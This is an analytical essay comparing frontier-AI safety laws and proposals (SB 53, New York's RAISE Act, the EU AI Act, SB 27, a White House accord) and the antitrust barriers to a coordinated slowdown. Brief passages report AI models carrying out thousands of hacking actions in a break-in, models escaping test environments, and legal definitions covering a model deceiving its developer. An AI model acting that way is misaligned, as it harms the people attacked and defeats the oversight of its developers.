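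California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) sets two thresholds, according to its text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A "frontier developer" is one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a basic report with each new model of that size, tell the state about critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A "large" frontier developer, whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

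New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds. The law firm Davis Polk explains that large developers must also register with a new state office and help pay for it.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Revenue threshold for the heaviest duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical incident | Depends on severity | 15 days | 72 hours |
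| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The American fines are tiny relative to the largest firms' revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. If SB 53 deters such a firm, it therefore probably does so through publicity. The maximum European fine for a company with yearly revenue of $50 billion would be $1.5 billion.

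SB 53 also leaves the content of the framework to the developer. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that the bill sets no particular standards and only makes developers explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Because a developer can break the law by breaking its own promises, one that promises more takes on more legal risk. The law therefore preserves much of the difference between strict and lax firms, and gives the strict ones a new reason to promise less. A developer may weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

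Publication is still useful because rivals in the pacing models hold back only if they can see what the others are doing. The law firm DWT (2025) points out that SB 53 makes developers put their reports on their websites, whereas the EU's comparable disclosures go to regulators. Customers and rivals can therefore read the Californian reports.

### The objection to regulating only the largest models

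California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. The bill would have required their developers to get outside audits and be able to shut the models down, and would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts that the bill also placed duties on companies that supply computing power.

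In his veto message, Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting.

This is a good argument for a law that covers more models, but the veto left California with no law. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same computing threshold as the vetoed bill. The two bills differ much more in what they require than in whom they cover, so the burden on developers was probably at least as important a reason for the veto as the gap in coverage.

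The legislature conceded Newsom's point in SB 53's findings, which state that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that the state may then need more legislation. For now, the legislature wanted to avoid burdening small companies "behind the frontier".

The two bills also differ in how the definition can change. California's *SB 1047* would have created a board and required yearly regulations to update the definition. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology reviews the thresholds each year but can only recommend that the legislature change them.

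### Many Claude models fall below the line

Anthropic disclosed on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new performance records. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that the company attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows a model's first stage of training. California's SB 53 also counts that training, so most of these models are not "frontier models" under the law.

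That does not free Anthropic from SB 53. A developer needs only one model above 10^26 operations to be a frontier developer, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that the disclosure is consistent with the largest Claude models exceeding that threshold. But a developer has to publish a report and apply its framework only for models above the threshold. Anthropic has promised regular risk reports anyway. A less careful firm with equally efficient models could stay below the threshold and publish nothing.

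The American threshold is therefore already a poor measure of what a model can do, and it will get worse if training becomes more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, a model that needs 2 × 10^26 operations today could be matched with under 10^26 in about eight months, and with 10^25 in under three years. The European threshold will have the same problem later, though the Commission can partly correct for it by using its power to designate smaller models.

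LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on California's policy, warned that fixed thresholds are especially likely to become obsolete, but defended them because they help keep a law narrow and in proportion to the risk. The number of operations is also a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts.

The revenue threshold is weak in a different way because it depends on the previous year's sales. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in a year. A firm growing at that rate could go from $400 million to nearly $5 billion before the heavier duties applied to it.

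SB 53 also does not require developers to report every accident involving a model it covers. During the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's models carried out 17,600 hacking actions in five days, according to an account quoted by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The law defines a critical safety incident by death, injury, catastrophic damage, or a model deceiving its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Unless the models deceived OpenAI in this way, the company seems to have had no duty under SB 53 to report the break-in.

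### Have the rules weakened?

Governments have both weakened and strengthened AI rules since 2025.

| Date | Event | Effect on safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | The European Commission drops a proposed law on liability for AI | Weaker than planned |
| July 2025 | The US Senate rejects a ban on state AI laws | State laws survive |
| August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models begin | Stricter |
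| November 2025 | The Commission proposes delaying EU rules for high-risk uses | Weaker, if adopted |
| December 2025 | President Trump orders agencies to challenge state AI laws | Threat to state laws |
| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | Stricter |
| March 2026 | New York amends the RAISE Act | Weaker than the first version |
| November 2026 | California's government recommends mandatory standards | Stricter, if adopted |

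The European delay covered rules on uses of AI such as hiring and lending, not the duties on the largest general-purpose models. The Commission wanted to move the main deadline from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and it presented the change as part of a wider effort to simplify rules and make European firms more competitive. Unfinished standards would justify a delay even if European firms had no foreign rivals, so competition is only part of the explanation.

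In the United States, officials have tied the case against state laws more openly to competition. Trump's order of December 11, 2025 describes a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI. It calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant" state ones, as quoted in DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A single national rule would save companies some trouble whether it was strict or lax, but the demand that it also be minimally burdensome resembles a race to the bottom.

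Congress has not agreed to override state AI laws. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on them in 2025, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. A newer draft, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on model development for three years. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December 2026, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

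State legislators weakened their own bills too. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists changes to SB 53 made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

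New York's amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Under the original bill, a developer could have been fined $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. Governor Kathy Hochul justified the amendments by saying that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (memorandum quoted in DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Her reason hardly explains the smaller fines, though it could explain clearer definitions. The amendments brought the law close to California's, although New York kept its shorter reporting deadline. California, the first state to act, therefore gave other states a model to copy and also led New York to weaken its stricter rules.

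Legislators often weakened bills before passing them, but the laws still gave developers more duties than they had before. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with a law on frontier AI. In a simple race to the bottom, states would have repealed such laws or declined to copy them.

California's latest recommendations, announced in November 2026 in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), are for baseline standards that all AI companies must follow, independent testing throughout development and a state power to order emergency shutdowns. Officials linked the recommendations to incidents in which models had escaped test environments. Visible accidents seem to have pushed California towards stricter rules while the federal government was pushing for looser ones.

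### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on promises instead of a statute. On September 29, 2026, companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

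The six firms on the list include SpaceX, whose xAI received an F in the safety index, so the list is not limited to careful firms. But it omits Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, the four developers in that index without a published safety framework. It also omits Microsoft and Amazon, which have frameworks.

An auditor can check whether a company follows its own controls, which would help customers who cannot judge safety themselves. How much audits help depends on the standards due in January and on whether anyone publishes the results. The accord does not stop customers from moving to firms outside it.

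### Proposals to slow development

Some proposals would limit the speed of development as well as require reports about it. Amodei, who opposes a general pause, set out one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside evaluators inside the labs and a government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

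OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that each lab adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. A lab would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea but pointed out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning.

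Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of abilities, Radar Digital reports. A legal limit based on loss would have treated them alike. Such a limit could also push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which has dangers of its own. Anthropic would rather combine tests of what a model can do, whether it can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building its successor.

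In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting how companies use their computing power. Each company would log all its computing work, and auditors would check how much of it went into making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% of the computing power goes to serving customers. They concede that companies could cheat on a basic version of the scheme, but estimate that extra checks could keep the error to about 6%.

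SB 27, a bill introduced in California on December 7, would write a similar cap into law from April 2027. It would also make developers wait before using a new model to automate their research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues explain in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) that it would cover developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors. Mowshowitz also supports it in *RTFB* (2026), although a year earlier he would have feared a clumsy or overaggressive version. The bill would limit speed directly. In the model of three racing labs, limiting speed did far more than a minimum safety budget.

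### Do these rules protect the firms that ask for them?

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that large American labs are warning of danger just as cheap Chinese open-weight models threaten their business.

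The suspicion is reasonable because a compliance programme that costs $10 million a year takes 10% of revenue at a firm that earns $100 million, but 0.02% at one that earns $50 billion. When Europe's privacy law took effect, websites at first dropped small advertising vendors, although the law treated large and small firms broadly alike.

Who has to comply with a rule is a better guide to its effects than a company's motive for supporting it. In several of the race models, a firm that fears a disaster asks for the same rule as a firm that wants less competitive pressure, because both gain when everyone slows down. SB 27 would exempt a newcomer that spends less than $1 billion on research, and SB 53 exempts small firms from most of its duties. Such rules burden incumbents more than their smaller challengers. The charge of regulatory capture is stronger against a licence that every developer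 must buy, or a ban on open-weight models, whose developers often compete on price.

Anthropic's lobbying gives some evidence against the idea that it wants rules heavy enough to shut out rivals. Politico published a bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and it would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws. The leaked bill fits better with the worry that a company can capture regulation by keeping it light.

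### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

American antitrust law makes it risky for developers to sign a contract to slow down together. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to delay better products closely resembles a promise to sell fewer of them. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

A good purpose is not enough to defend an agreement between competitors under US antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making a similar argument. Joint testing standards carry less legal risk, since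 courts usually weigh their benefits against any harm to competition.

Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, 2026, claiming that their leaders' public support for an AI slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers will need evidence of an agreement, because similar behaviour by competitors is not illegal in itself. American law also generally lets competitors lobby together for legislation, even legislation that would restrict competition.

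That distinction makes the pacing models relevant, because the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* sign no agreement. Each watches the other and speeds up only if its rival does, which the law generally permits. Pachocki's proposal that labs adopt limits individually is legally safer for the same reason. But pacing depends on seeing a rival's unreleased work, and exchanging that information could itself be evidence of an agreement.

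Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. The case for a waiver is that lawyers will otherwise stop companies from sharing warnings or agreeing on a short pause after an accident. The Defense Production Act provides a precedent, since it gives companies an antitrust defence for some voluntary agreements that the government approves and supervises.

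*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". Technical cooperation between carmakers has led to collusion. In 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required, and fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. AI developers with a broad exemption could likewise agree on a low standard of safety, or delay a cheaper product and claim they were doing so for safety.

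Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Guidance would probably be enough for sharing information about accidents. For a slowdown, a law that sets the limits would be better than an exemption, because companies would be following a public rule instead of a private agreement. A law could also bind developers that would never have joined the talks.

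### Whom should a rule cover?

The same firm can be covered under one threshold but not another. The table applies the thresholds to four invented developers, assuming that all but the second offer their models in the EU.

| Developer | Largest model (operations) | Revenue | Research spending | EU duties for severe risks | SB 53 | SB 27, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 3 × 10^26 | $20 billion | $10 billion | Yes | All duties | Yes |
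| Rich lab with no product yet | 2 × 10^26 | None | $2 billion | No | Lighter duties | Yes |
| Efficient rival | 5 × 10^25 | $2 billion | $1.5 billion | Yes | None | Yes |
| Small open-weight developer | 5 × 10^24 | $50 million | $100 million | Only if designated | None | No |

Exempting small firms makes entry easier, but revenue is the wrong measure of size if the concern is that firms will race at the expense of safety. A well-funded lab with little revenue could be close behind the incumbent, and in the example based on Armstrong and colleagues' model, exempting a close rival allowed it to win by being less safe. Research spending identifies such a lab much better than revenue does, though a threshold based on it would still miss a firm whose cheap model becomes dangerous.

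A rule based on capability would cover that model. According to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, California's 2025 expert report argued that fixed thresholds are both too narrow and too broad, and that a small model able to help design malware deserves more scrutiny than a large one used only for business analysis. But a developer learns what its model can do only after training it, and a regulator has to trust the tests. Computing power could serve as a first filter. Suppose every developer of a model trained with more than 10^24 operations had to pay $50,000 for a standard test, and only models that showed dangerous abilities faced the full duties. The small developer in the table would spend 0.1% of its revenue on the test.

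A single minimum safety standard for every seller in a market would do the most to stop customers from moving to less safe products, though it would also take away part of a newcomer's advantage. It would have to cover model providers as well as the firms that build on their models, since a weak standard for downstream firms alone can backfire. Because the standard would apply to sales, it would cover Chinese developers as well as Californian ones. It would also cover a cloud company that rents out an open-weight model, but not a person who runs the same weights at home.
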